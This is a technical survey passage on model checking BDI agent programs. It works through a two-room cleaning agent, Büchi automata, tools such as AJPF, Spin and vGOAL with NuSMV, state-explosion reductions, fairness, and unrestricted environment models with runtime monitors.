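The principles require two kinds of argument. Some are consistency requirements, for example that an agent never intends what it believes to be impossible. Proving such a principle requires showing that no step of any program can lead to a configuration that violates it, and a single violating configuration refutes it. Other principles state that one attitude does not imply another, for example that intending something does not imply believing that it will happen. One program with one suitable configuration proves a principle of this kind. The proof shows that the language permits such a configuration, but not that every program has one.

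Whether a principle holds can depend heavily on how one reads its formulas. One example is the principle that an agent doesn't desire φ if it believes φ is false, applied to goals in GOAL. If φ describes the present, the principle fails, as it should, because an agent that wants room 1 to be clean usually believes that it isn't. If φ says that room 1 will be clean at some point, the principle is sensible, but GOAL's belief and goal bases contain no formulas about the future, so one would first have to define what it means for an agent to believe such a formula.

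A theorem about a language doesn't have to be proved again for each new program, but it doesn't establish whether a particular agent will clean its rooms. It also depends on the language's exact semantic rules. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives a formal semantics for communication in an agent language of this kind. Once a message from another agent can change what an agent believes or wants, an inductive proof needs a new case for each rule that processes messages, and a law that held for isolated agents may fail.

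## Generating the state graph and checking the property on it

Every proof so far required someone to supply the hard part, such as an invariant, a chain of "ensures" steps or a list of premises. If a program has finitely many configurations, a model checker can search them all instead, and the user supplies only the program, a model of its environment and the property.

### Searching for every reachable configuration

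A depth-first search applies the rules of the operational semantics over and over:

```
explore(c):
    add c to visited
    for each configuration d with c → d:
        record the step c → d
        if visited does not contain d:
            explore(d)
```

Calling `explore` on the initial configuration generates the whole graph. When c has no untried successors, the search backtracks to the configuration from which it reached c and continues there. The search must end for the cleaning agent because there are only finitely many belief sets, goal sets and remainders of plans.

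Suppose the search fires the room-1 rule first. The agent cleans room 1, recharges in room 2, cleans room 2 and recharges again, after which no rule applies. Only the initial configuration still has an untried successor, because the room-2 rule could also fire there. This second branch leads through new configurations until the agent has cleaned both rooms and moved right, with only `charge` left to do. The first branch also passed through that configuration, ⟨{room2, clean1, clean2}, {}, {charge}⟩, so the search stops there. It has found 27 configurations and 27 steps.

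Of the 27 configurations, 19 are in the middle of a plan. If we keep only the other 8, which have an empty plan base, and count each full cycle as one transition, we get a graph with 8 states and 8 transitions. P1, P2, Q1 and Q2 are the intermediate states from the hand proof.

| State | Room | Battery | Believed clean | Goals | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | charged | none | `clean1`, `clean2` | P1 by `suck`; Q1 by `moveR; suck` |
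| P1 | 1 | flat | room 1 | `clean2` | P2 by `moveR; charge` |
| P2 | 2 | charged | room 1 | `clean2` | P3 by `suck` |
| P3 | 2 | flat | both | none | end by `charge` |
| Q1 | 2 | flat | room 2 | `clean1` | Q2 by `charge` |
| Q2 | 2 | charged | room 2 | `clean1` | Q3 by `moveL; suck` |
| Q3 | 1 | flat | both | none | end by `moveR; charge` |
| end | 2 | charged | both | none | none |

This table shows that the three-step property holds. Every path of three transitions from the start ends in P3 or Q3, and the agent believes both rooms are clean in each of these states, so [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) is true at the start. The formula with ⟨vac³⟩ is also true, since such paths exist. No path has five transitions, which is why we could derive [vac⁵]⊥.

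The naive translation by Alechina and colleagues allowed 64 combinations of beliefs and goals, of which 36 satisfy A1. The invariant (Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1) ∧ (Bclean2 ∨ Gclean2) leaves 16 of those. The search visits only 8 of the 16, without anyone having to find the invariant. Its result covers only this start state, whereas the invariant proof covered several.

### Checking a property of whole runs

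The checker can test some properties during the search. For example, to verify that the agent never believes it is in both rooms at once, the checker examines each configuration it finds. If one fails, the path from the start to that configuration is a counterexample, which the user can follow step by step to find the bug.

"Eventually both rooms are clean" needs a different method, because no finite path refutes it. However long a room has been dirty, the agent might still clean it later. The usual method is to use a Büchi automaton to look for an infinite run that violates the property. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences and accepts a sequence if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. As before, done stands for Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2.

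1. Negate the property. The negation of "eventually done" is "always not done".
2. Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. Here one accepting state q is enough. The automaton stays in q as long as done is false, and has no move once done is true.
3. Build the product of the agent's graph and the automaton. Its states are pairs of an agent state and an automaton state, and it has a transition only where both can move.
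4. Search the product for a cycle that the agent can reach from the start and that contains an accepting state. If there is one, it gives a counterexample. If there is none, every run has the property.

For the cleaning agent, the product consists of start, P1, P2, Q1 and Q2, each paired with q. P2 leads to P3 and Q2 leads to Q3, and in both P3 and Q3 done is true and the automaton has no move. The five pairs contain no cycle, so every run eventually reaches done.

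In the program with the missing `moveL`, the room-1 rule takes the agent from Q2 back to Q1, so the product contains the cycle Q1, Q2, Q1. The checker reports the path from start to Q1, followed by this cycle.

If an "eventually" property fails on a finite graph, there is always a counterexample that consists of a path leading into a loop. Any infinite run that violates the property gives an infinite path through the product that visits accepting states infinitely often. The product has finitely many states, so the path must visit some accepting state twice. Following the path to the first visit, then repeating the part between the two visits forever, gives a violating run, although not necessarily the original one. It's therefore enough to search for reachable loops that contain an accepting state.

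Alpern and Schneider treat a stopped run as repeating its last state forever, so the checker can add a loop to any configuration without successors. The loop at end is not a counterexample, because done is true there. In the program with the altered room-2 rule, the agent can get stuck in room 2 with a flat battery and only `suck` left in its plan. The loop at that configuration is a counterexample, but it appears only in the graph of single steps, because a graph whose transitions are completed cycles leaves out a cycle that never finishes.

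More complicated properties, such as "always, if the agent has the goal `clean1`, it eventually believes `clean1`", need larger automata. A run violates this property if it reaches a state where the agent has the goal `clean1` and never believes `clean1` from then on. The automaton for such runs starts in one state and can move nondeterministically, where the violation begins, to a second, accepting state, where it can remain only while Bclean1 is false. The product has eleven states: all eight agent states paired with the first automaton state, and start, Q1 and Q2 paired with the second. The last three contain no cycle, so the property holds.

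### Translating the program into the checker's language

A general-purpose model checker has an input language of its own. The input language of the checker Spin is Promela, in which we could write the cleaning agent like this:

```
do
:: atomic { g1 && bat -> room = 1; clean1 = true; g1 = false; bat = false }
:: atomic { g2 && bat -> room = 2; clean2 = true; g2 = false; bat = false }
:: atomic { !bat      -> room = 2; bat = true }
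:: else -> break
od
```

Each line is an option with a condition before the arrow. Spin explores every option whose condition is true, and `atomic` makes it treat the assignments as one step. The model has the right eight states, but somebody wrote it by hand based on what the plans are meant to do. If the real program lacked `moveL`, the model's first line would still set `room = 1`, so Spin would find no error.

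An automatic translation avoids this problem. *Verifying multi-agent programs by model checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) translates programs in the agent language AgentSpeak either into Promela for Spin or into Java for Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. The user writes the properties in a simplified BDI logic. The translator has to encode beliefs, goals and plans in data structures that the checker can handle. According to *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008), this encoding is complex, and each new agent language requires repeating at least part of the work. The generated models were also very difficult to read, which makes it harder to relate a counterexample to the original program.

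### Running the interpreter inside the checker

Most agent languages already have an interpreter that implements their operational semantics. If the checker runs the interpreter, nobody has to translate the agent program into a modelling language. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) uses this approach, and *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes it in full. AJPF checks programs in several BDI languages, including Gwendolen, which AJPF's developers created while designing the system.

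AJPF has two parts. The first is a library of Java classes for writing interpreters, which includes semantic rules and data structures for beliefs, plans and intentions. Writing and debugging an interpreter for GOAL with this library took about two weeks. The second is an extended version of JPF. JPF runs Java code in a virtual machine that can save its state, return to an earlier choice and try another option, so it can carry out the search described above on any Java program with finitely many states. Here the Java program consists of the interpreter, the agents, a model of their environment and the automaton for the negated property.

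Each time an agent completes a reasoning cycle, the automaton reads the new state. In the GOAL interpreter, a cycle consists of choosing a conditional action and carrying it out. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* that AJPF abandons a branch when the automaton has no possible state left, because the current run can no longer violate the property, and reports a violation when the run enters a loop of accepting states.

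To read a state, the automaton needs truth values for formulas about the agents. AJPF has five kinds of basic formula:

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f follows from the beliefs of agent ag |
| G(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals and ag has selected a plan for it |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, performed by ag |
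| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

To evaluate B, AJPF calls the method that the interpreter uses to decide whether the agent believes something, such as when it tests a plan's condition. Properties and plans are therefore checked against the same definition of belief. For example, AJPF would detect that the `allclean` postcondition discussed earlier was forgotten, unless the program has a Prolog-style rule that derives `allclean` from other beliefs. For goals, AJPF inspects the agent's intentions, because its agents keep no separate list of goals.

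These operators do not nest, so users cannot ask what one agent believes about another agent's beliefs. But they can combine B and P to check the property "always, if the agent believes `clean1`, then `clean1` is true in the environment". The SimpleAPL proofs had to assume this. Here users can check it, although only against the environment model they have written.

The search also depends on recognising states it has already visited, but a Java program often stores data unrelated to the agent. Suppose the interpreter counts the agent's reasoning cycles. In the program with the missing `moveL`, the agent keeps returning to Q1, but the counter is higher each time, so the checker treats every visit as a new state and never detects the loop. Dennis and colleagues therefore mark such fields for JPF to ignore when it compares states.

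A result from AJPF is only as reliable as the interpreter it uses. The GOAL interpreter implements a variant of the published semantics, and its developers did not prove the two equivalent. This gap matters less if the same interpreter also runs the agent once deployed. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* still gives this reason for using AJPF with Gwendolen. The 2026 paper stresses that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, and does so before deployment, so the check doesn't slow the agent down.

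In *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter*, Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk (2010) built a new model checker directly on top of the GOAL interpreter instead of adapting one for Java. The interpreter generates the agent's states, and the checker only has to translate properties into Büchi automata and keep track of visited states. It checks the property on the fly, while generating the graph, so it can stop at the first violation. In a comparison on blocks-world programs with one deterministic agent, it was faster than AJPF and a checker written in the rewriting language Maude. However, it handles only single agents.

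### Generating the graph first

A third method uses the agent language's own tools to generate the complete state graph, then passes it to a fast general-purpose checker. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, do this for vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for systems of several agents. Their translator starts from the initial state. In each round it computes what every agent could do next, combines these options in every possible way, and keeps the resulting states for the next round. States in which no agent has any goals are final. A state includes each agent's current goal but not the goals queued behind it, so the translator can reuse a state's successors when the same beliefs and current goals recur.

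The translator writes the graph as input for NuSMV or Storm. NuSMV checks properties in a temporal logic that can distinguish "on every path" from "on some path". Storm works with probabilities, which the translator calculates from the success rates the user gives for the agents' actions.

Yang and Holvoet prove that the graph is equivalent to the semantics of vGOAL. But a year later they found that it did not match how the interpreter ran the same programs. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* (2025), they trace the difference to when the next state begins. The translator waits until every agent has finished its current action, while the interpreter made new decisions as soon as one agent had finished.

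They illustrate the problem with two robots that travel through separate intermediate locations to a shared destination. Only one robot may enter at a time, and Robot 1 has priority if both ask at once. In the graph, both robots always reach their intermediate locations together, so Robot 1 always goes first. In the running system, the robot that arrives first goes first, and that may be Robot 2. NuSMV could thus have confirmed the property "Robot 1 always enters first" although it was false in the running system. This mismatch arose even though the two programs shared the code that updates each agent, because they combined the updates differently.

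Yang and Holvoet changed the interpreter to wait for all agents, because letting the graph include every order of arrival would have made it exponentially larger. As a result, a robot with a short task may stand idle while another finishes a long journey. Yang and Holvoet split long moves into short ones to reduce this waiting.

### Measured sizes and times

Published experiments used very different programs, properties and computers, so their times are only roughly comparable. The Spin and JPF results in the table below come from the AgentSpeak work, and Dennis and colleagues reported them alongside their own. Each time for the 2024 entries is the total for generating the graph and checking it with NuSMV.

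| Year | Scenario | Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 2006 | two robots collect and burn two pieces of garbage | AgentSpeak translated for Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| by 2006 | the same | AgentSpeak translated for JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| 2011 | the same, rewritten in Gwendolen | AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |
| 2024 | three warehouse robots, one delivery each | vGOAL with NuSMV | 1,799 | 92 seconds |
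| 2024 | the same robots, three deliveries each | vGOAL with NuSMV | 45,743 | 7.4 hours |
| 2025 | three warehouse robots, seven locations | vGOAL | 1,186 | 41 seconds |
| 2025 | the same task, fifteen locations | vGOAL | 2,635 | 219 seconds |

The first three times are out of date because they come from old computers and old versions of the tools. Dennis and colleagues already noted in 2011 that JPF had become much faster, but Yang and Holvoet still cited the 65 seconds and 9 hours in 2024 as evidence that AJPF is slow. The comparison does still show where the time went. AJPF examined a fourteenth as many states as Spin but took about 500 times as long, because JPF has to execute many Java instructions for each transition. Spin checked about 5,000 states per second, and AJPF checked less than one.

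In the vGOAL experiments, the bottleneck was generating the state graph. For the largest system, generation took almost seven hours, while NuSMV checked the graph in 24 minutes. Generation also slowed down as the graph grew, from about 20 states per second in the smallest system to fewer than 2 in the largest. These runs used a 2020 laptop. A faster machine would shorten the times but would not change how they grow with the size of the graph.

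To find errors sooner, Yang and Holvoet also split the largest system into eleven smaller ones. Three contained a single robot with all its goals, and eight contained all three robots with one goal each. Together the eleven systems had about 24,000 states, which took 24 minutes to generate. An error in any of them shows that the full system is faulty, but even if all eleven pass, the full system may still contain an error that only arises when several robots each have several deliveries.

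In the 2025 experiments, splitting the long moves more than doubled the number of states and made the check take five times as long. It also reduced the time spent on moves in the longest execution from 26 units to 17. The split was probably worthwhile, since the check happens once and the robots move every day.

The number of states also depends on the property. Dennis and colleagues checked several properties of a contract-net program, in which a manager agent asks other agents in turn to take on a task. With three agents and one task, AJPF explored:

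- 79 states for "eventually agent 2 or agent 3 has the task as a goal"
- 106 states for "eventually the task is done in the environment"
- 152 states for "eventually the manager believes the task is done"
- 281 states for "always, if agent 2 has the goal, it eventually acts on it"

The first three fit the way the search works. AJPF can abandon a run as soon as the "eventually" comes true, and an agent presumably adopts the goal before it does the task and before the manager learns of the result. The last property has no point at which AJPF can abandon a run this way, and it needs a larger automaton, like the two-state one above.

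Recent work also applies model checking to agent systems that have no BDI program. *UFO3* (2025) presents a system that distributes tasks among several devices, and uses the model checker TLC to check a specification of its orchestrator. For three tasks, three devices and a limited queue of events, TLC generated 93,633 states, of which 7,168 were distinct, and found no deadlock or violation of the specified invariants. The search reached each distinct state 13 times on average, and without a record of visited states it would have explored that state's successors again each time. TLC identifies states by short fingerprints, so it could mistake a new state for an old one and skip it, but it estimated the probability of this at 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The result applies to the specification, which people wrote separately from the code.

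*Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts a graph from agent workflow code. One example, an email-sorting workflow, has 8 nodes and 7 edges, while an equivalent Promela model takes about 60 lines of handwritten code. The nodes are workflow steps rather than configurations of an agent, so the graph is small and easy to obtain but contains much less information than the graphs above. It can show that the workflow can't skip an approval step, for example, but not what the agent believed when it asked for approval.

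### State explosion and how to reduce it

The number of states typically grows exponentially with the size of the system, a problem called state explosion. For example, suppose a cleaning agent has n rooms, can go directly from any room to any other and always charges in the last one. Between cycles it can reach n·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ states, which is 8 for two rooms, 6,144 for ten and about 11.5 million for twenty. Adding agents has a similar effect. Two cleaning agents in separate two-room houses have 8 × 8 = 64 joint states, and six have 262,144. Dennis and colleagues found exponential growth when they added agents to their contract-net and auction programs. Every percept that the environment may or may not deliver also adds branches.

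Several techniques reduce the number of states, and a checker can combine them.

Slicing can shrink the state graph as well as shorten a prover's input. Suppose the ten-room agent keeps a log of the order in which it cleaned the rooms, and no rule ever reads this log. States that differ only in their logs count as different states, so the number of states rises from 6,144 to almost 20 million. If the property doesn't mention the log either, a slicer can delete the log and reduce the number of states to 6,144 again. But it can't simply delete room 2 from the two-room program when checking whether the agent eventually cleans room 1, because cleaning room 2 empties the battery and changes the agent's location, both of which affect how the agent gets to room 1.

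Partial order reduction saves work when several agents act independently. If two agents clean separate houses, the order in which they move doesn't affect the final result, so the checker need not try every order. If the property concerns only the final state, the checker can let the first agent finish before the second starts, visiting 15 joint states instead of 64. Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012), in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, adapted both slicing and partial order reduction to agent programs, implemented them for GOAL, and reported savings in line with known results for ordinary programs.

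A checker can also treat a series of small steps as one atomic step and store only the state at the end. This is how we reduced the cleaning agent's 27 configurations to 8 states. In AJPF the reduction can be much larger, because a single reasoning cycle involves thousands of Java instructions whose intermediate states don't matter. When Bordini and colleagues checked that an agent eventually picks up a block, plain JPF visited 11,080 states in seven minutes, while AJPF visited 11 states in four seconds. Making the initialisation of the agents atomic typically saves 30 to 40 per cent of the time, since JPF repeats it whenever it backtracks that far.

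Atomic steps can hide violations, however. In all the flat-battery states in our table, the agent is in a room that it believes to be clean. A check of the eight states would confirm the property "whenever the battery is flat, the agent is in a clean room". The property is false, because an agent that has cleaned room 1 goes to room 2 to recharge and is then in a dirty room with a flat battery until it performs `charge`. Bordini and colleagues warn that properties must not depend on changes within a reasoning cycle. AJPF would probably catch this violation, because its steps are usually shorter than a whole plan, but it can miss others like it.

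With a symbolic representation, the checker stores sets of states as formulas instead of listing their members. For the agent with n rooms, we can describe all the states between cycles as follows. The agent's goals are exactly the rooms that are not yet clean, and one of three conditions holds:

- it is in the start state;
- its battery is charged, it is in the charging room, and at least one room is clean;
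- its battery is flat and the room it is in is clean.

Written as a formula, this description grows roughly in proportion to the number of rooms, yet for twenty rooms it covers 11.5 million states. A symbolic checker such as NuSMV works with such formulas, usually stored as binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent Boolean functions, and can calculate the successors of a whole set of states at once. How much this helps depends on whether the reachable states form a simple pattern, and Dennis and colleagues caution that the diagrams can become huge too for realistic systems.

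The vGOAL tools benefit only partly from NuSMV because their translator lists every state, one at a time, before NuSMV begins. This step took seven hours for the largest system. Avoiding it would require translating the program's rules into NuSMV's language and letting NuSMV work out the states itself. Someone would then have to encode the agent's reasoning in that language and show that the encoding is faithful, which was also the difficulty with the early AgentSpeak translations.

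## Representing what the environment may do

Both the proofs about the cleaning agent and its graph of eight states depend on the SimpleAPL assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct and its actions always succeed. Under this assumption, only the agent has choices, and once it has picked a rule, its plan can go only one way. In a real house, the vacuum cleaner may fail to pick up the dirt, or somebody may walk in with muddy shoes.

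Both methods can represent actions with uncertain results and events outside the agent's control. In the axioms, an action with an uncertain result has several possible outcomes joined by "or", and an outside event is an extra action that the environment performs. In the state graph, each possible response of the environment has its own branch.

### Cleaning that may fail

Suppose `suck` always empties the battery but sometimes leaves the room dirty. The agent can see the result, so its beliefs remain correct. SimpleAPL cannot specify such an action because it allows only one postcondition for each precondition. PDL can represent it because an action's relation may link one state to several others.

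In room 1, `suck` now has two postconditions: `clean1`, `-battery` if it works, and just `-battery` if it fails. For an action with two possible outcomes, we can replace A3 and A5 with

```
f_b(prec) ∧ Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂  →  [α]( (f_b(post₁) ∧ Φ₁) ∨ (f_b(post₂) ∧ Φ₂) )
f_b(prec) ∧ Φᵢ       →  ⟨α⟩( f_b(postᵢ) ∧ Φᵢ )                          for i = 1 and i = 2
```

where Φ₁ contains no proposition from post₁, and Φ₂ none from post₂. Each outcome needs its own Φ because a failed attempt changes less than a successful one. After a failure, for example, the agent still has the goal `clean1`. The original A5 would be too weak here. It guarantees that `suck` has some run, but every run might be a failure.

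For the first use of `suck` in room 1, we get

start → [suck](P1 ∨ F1), where F1 = Broom1 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Gclean2

As before, P1 is the state with room 1 clean and a flat battery. F1 is the state after a failed attempt. The theorem [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) is now false. The agent can fail, recharge and fail again, so we can derive start → ⟨vac³⟩(¬Bclean1 ∧ ¬Bclean2). The theorem with ⟨vac³⟩ is still true, since every attempt may also succeed.

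Blind commitment also holds when `suck` can fail. If `suck` works in room 1, the agent believes `clean1`, and if it fails, Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1 still holds. The same applies to room 2, so if no rule can fire, both rooms are clean. However, the agent may run forever.

The graph of completed cycles grows from 8 states and 8 transitions to 13 states and 20 transitions, and three of the original eight states have more successors. In every state, the agent's goals are exactly the rooms it has not yet cleaned.

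| State | Room | Battery | Believed clean | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | charged | none | P1 or F1 by `suck`; Q1 or F2 by `moveR; suck` |
| F1 (new) | 1 | flat | none | R by `moveR; charge` |
| F2 (new) | 2 | flat | none | R by `charge` |
| R (new) | 2 | charged | none | P1 or F1 by `moveL; suck`; Q1 or F2 by `suck` |
| P2 | 2 | charged | room 1 | P3 or PF by `suck` |
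| PF (new) | 2 | flat | room 1 | P2 by `charge` |
| Q2 | 2 | charged | room 2 | Q3 or QF by `moveL; suck` |
| QF (new) | 1 | flat | room 2 | Q2 by `moveR; charge` |

P1, P3, Q1, Q3 and end have the same successors as before.

"Eventually both rooms are clean" is now false. A model checker could report the path from start to F2, followed by the loop F2, R, F2, in which the agent forever tries to clean room 2, fails and recharges. The earlier liveness proof also fails here. It requires twice the number of goals, plus one if the battery is flat, to fall by one in every cycle. A failed attempt raises this quantity by one, because it empties the battery without removing a goal.

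### Ruling out endless failure

The loop is a correct counterexample, but most people would not blame the program for it. We can exclude it with the fairness assumption that if the agent uses `suck` infinitely often, the action succeeds infinitely often. We then check the property "if the assumption holds, eventually both rooms are clean".

A counterexample to this new property would need a loop that satisfies the assumption and in which a room is always dirty. The only loops in the 13-state graph are among F1, F2 and R, between P2 and PF, and between Q2 and QF. Each contains attempts but no success, so each violates the assumption and the property holds.

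A proof uses the assumption as a premise. Suppose some run never makes both rooms clean. The agent then always has a goal left and can always recharge, so it uses `suck` infinitely often. By the premise, `suck` succeeds infinitely often. But each success removes one of the agent's two goals, and nothing restores a goal, so `suck` can succeed at most twice, which is a contradiction.

The fairness that de Boer and colleagues assumed for GOAL programs ensures that the agent keeps using `suck`, but not that `suck` ever works.

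PDL cannot express the fairness assumption, because it concerns runs that never end. It can express something related:

start → [vac\*]⟨vac\*⟩(Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2)

This means that the agent can still succeed however the run has gone so far. It is true in the 13-state graph because every state has a path to P3, Q3 or end. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p > 0, the probability of failing forever is zero, and the agent needs 2/p attempts on average, or 2.5 if p is 0.8.

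Probabilities are useful when failures are rare but matter. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, first verified that a simulated aircraft with a perfect sensor always turns right when an object approaches head-on. They then used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to model a sensor that is right only 95 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the aircraft flies on. The property "always turns right" is then false, so the useful question is how often the aircraft fails to turn. Regulators ask a similar question, because they require failures with more serious consequences to be less probable.

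### Dirt that returns

Now suppose `suck` always works, but a clean room may become dirty again. We represent this by an action `dirt1`, with precondition `clean1` and postcondition `-clean1`, and a similar action `dirt2`. The environment performs these actions, and the agent senses the result. If the actions can happen only between cycles, the program expression becomes (vac ∪ dirt1 ∪ dirt2)\*. To let dirt appear in the middle of a plan, we would have to interleave these actions with its steps.

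Muddy shoes have the same effect as the earlier action `spill`. A programmer could keep `spill` out of every plan but cannot prevent muddy shoes.

Blind commitment now fails, as the following derivation shows:

```
1   Bclean1 → ⟨dirt1⟩⊤                         A5
2   Bclean1 → [dirt1]¬Bclean1                  A3
3   Bclean1 → ¬Gclean1                         A1
4   ¬Gclean1 → [dirt1]¬Gclean1                 no action adds a goal
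5   Bclean1 → ⟨dirt1⟩(¬Bclean1 ∧ ¬Gclean1)     from 1 to 4
```

Line 4 does not follow from the printed axioms. It is an instance of the scheme ¬Gp → [α]¬Gp, which we needed earlier to repair them.

The graph has 21 states and 34 transitions. It is larger because any room the agent has cleaned may still be clean or may be dirty again. In four of the states, the agent has recharged for the last time and has no goals. Both rooms are clean in only one of these. In the other three, the agent stands in room 2 with a full battery and does not clean the dirt that remains.

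No fairness assumption helps here, because if dirt returns to room 1 even once before the agent has cleaned room 2, the rooms will never both be clean, however favourable the environment is afterwards. In PDL terms, some reachable states have no continuation that leads to success. The failure is therefore a fault in the program, not just bad luck as it was when `suck` could fail.

The fault is that the rules for cleaning depend on goals the agent has already dropped. SimpleAPL lets the programmer leave out the goal condition, so we could use a rule that reacts to the dirt itself, and another like it for room 2:

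```
<- battery and -clean1 | if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}
```

With these rules, both rooms eventually become clean if dirt eventually stops arriving. We can prove this with the old quantity by counting dirty rooms instead of goals. Without the assumption that dirt stops arriving, the property is still false, because each room may always get dirty again before the agent has cleaned the other one.

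In CASL, the change takes one extra condition, whatever the number of rooms:

CLEAN(r, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = suck ∧ IN(r, s)) ∨ (CLEAN(r, s) ∧ a ≠ dirt(r))

### Beliefs that may be wrong

In both variants the agent notices what happens. To allow false beliefs, we have to add the real state of the environment to the model, which Alechina and colleagues suggest but don't do. The preconditions and postconditions of actions would then describe the environment, and an agent could be wrong about whether an action is possible or what it achieved.

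Suppose `suck` may fail and the agent has no dirt sensor, so it believes a room is clean as soon as it has used `suck` there. Its beliefs and goals change exactly as in the original 8-state graph. The theorem [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) is true again, but it is much less useful because the agent's beliefs may be false. If each state also records the real condition of the rooms, there are 21 states, because each room the agent believes to be clean may be clean or dirty. The agent ends in one of four of these states, and both rooms are clean in only one of the four.

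### Allowing every combination of percepts

We can list what might go wrong for a vacuum cleaner in two rooms, but this is much harder for an aircraft or a satellite, and a detailed model of the physical world contains many assumptions that users of the result may never see. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* proposes leaving the physical world out of the model. The verifier lists every percept the agent can receive and uses an unrestricted environment, which may deliver any combination of these percepts in any order, whatever the agent has done.

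The properties then concern what the agent believes and decides, not what happens in the physical world.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a robot that has one plan for stopping when it believes there is an obstacle and another for following a path when it believes there is one. The two percepts give four cases: neither, only an obstacle, only a path, or both. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priorities, a robot that perceives both follows the path and hits the obstacle. Dennis says this is typical of the errors the method finds, where the program handles each event correctly on its own but not several at once.

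With n independent percepts, the environment can produce 2ⁿ combinations at every step, which is 8 for three percepts and 1,048,576 for twenty. In AJPF, the environment model picks a combination with a random number generator, and the checker explores every number the generator could have produced. To limit the branching, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues treat the agent's reasoning as instantaneous, so in their satellite study percepts change only when the agent acts.

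The result depends on having a complete list of percepts. In the satellite system, a separate program called the abstraction engine turns sensor readings into beliefs, such as low fuel pressure into "thruster x is broken". All such beliefs pass through this program, so the verifiers could get the list from its code. They found the messages an agent might receive by looking for send instructions in the other agents' code.

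The method found faults that simulation and hardware tests had missed. In some runs, for example, the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster was broken. In others, it had repaired a thruster that then reported a fault again. The satellite's developers had to write extra plans for such cases.

### What carries over to the real environment

If a property holds for every run in the unrestricted environment, it also holds in any real environment that delivers only percepts from the list, at the times the model allows. This is because every run in the real environment is also a run in the unrestricted one. Verifying the property therefore doesn't require knowing how the real environment works.

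This argument works only for properties of all runs. If the checker finds a run in which the agent succeeds, that run may depend on a sequence of percepts that never occurs in reality. A formula such as ⟨vac³⟩(Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) may therefore be true in the model but false in reality.

Counterexamples don't always carry over to the real environment either. Suppose the cleaning agent receives its five beliefs `room1`, `room2`, `clean1`, `clean2` and `battery` as percepts, in any of 32 combinations, and we check that its plans never block. One counterexample starts when the agent believes it is in neither room. Under the room-1 rule, it then tries to move left, which it can do only from room 2, so the plan blocks. The agent must be in one of the house's two rooms, so this counterexample is spurious unless the location sensor fails.

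In another counterexample, the agent is in room 2 with a charged battery and adopts the plan `moveL; suck`. After it moves, its next percepts show a flat battery, which can easily happen because moving also uses power. It cannot use `suck`, and under the non-interleaved strategy it cannot recharge until it has finished the plan. The problem did not appear under the original action specification because only `suck` drained the battery there.

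A person has to decide which counterexamples are spurious, and the decision can be debatable. When Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked an adaptive cruise control, the environment model included drivers who braked and accelerated at the same time. They point out that this may not be an overestimate, because a faulty sensor could report both at once.

Properties that use "eventually" usually fail in an unrestricted environment. Such an environment may never deliver the percept `clean1`, for example, just as `suck` may fail forever. To prove these properties, the verifier has to assume something about the environment.

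### Adding assumptions

One way to add an assumption is to write it into the property, as with fairness. The satellite study did this throughout. One assumption was that whenever the agent carries out a plan to reach a position, it eventually believes it is there. The theorem then has the form "if this assumption is true, then the satellite eventually holds its position", so any reader can see the condition.

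The other way is to remove combinations of percepts from the environment model. If the cleaning agent is always in exactly one room, only 16 of its 32 combinations remain. This makes the search smaller, whereas an assumption in the property makes the automaton larger. But somebody who reads only the theorem won't see the condition, because it is in the environment model.

The satellite study needed both. Its formation had eight possible position values, including "none". The percepts for being close to a position (8), having a plan to reach it (8), and having a broken thruster (3) alone give 2^19 = 524,288 combinations. The verifiers therefore considered only the middle position and varied which thrusters could break. The number of combinations in the table assumes that each supplied percept can be present or absent independently of the others.

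| Property, given that planning and moving succeed | Thrusters that may break | Combinations | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 4 | 33 | 12 seconds |
| the same, or it believes a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 256 | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
| it eventually believes it is holding its position, given that repairs work and no broken thruster forces it to abort | x | 16 | 2,754 | 9 minutes |

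The last result covers only one thruster because adding the assumptions about repairs to the other two made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

### Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

If an assumption is false in the real environment, the theorem may be false there too. A program called a runtime monitor can watch for this by observing the running system's percepts and actions and raising an alarm when they don't fit the environment model.

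Dennis describes a way to keep the monitor and the model consistent. The verifier writes the assumptions as a trace expression, a formal description of which sequences of events can occur. One tool turns this expression into an environment model for AJPF, and another turns it into a monitor. After each event, the monitor computes which events may come next and reports a violation if any other event occurs. The system might then record the violation, hand control to a human or switch to a safe mode.

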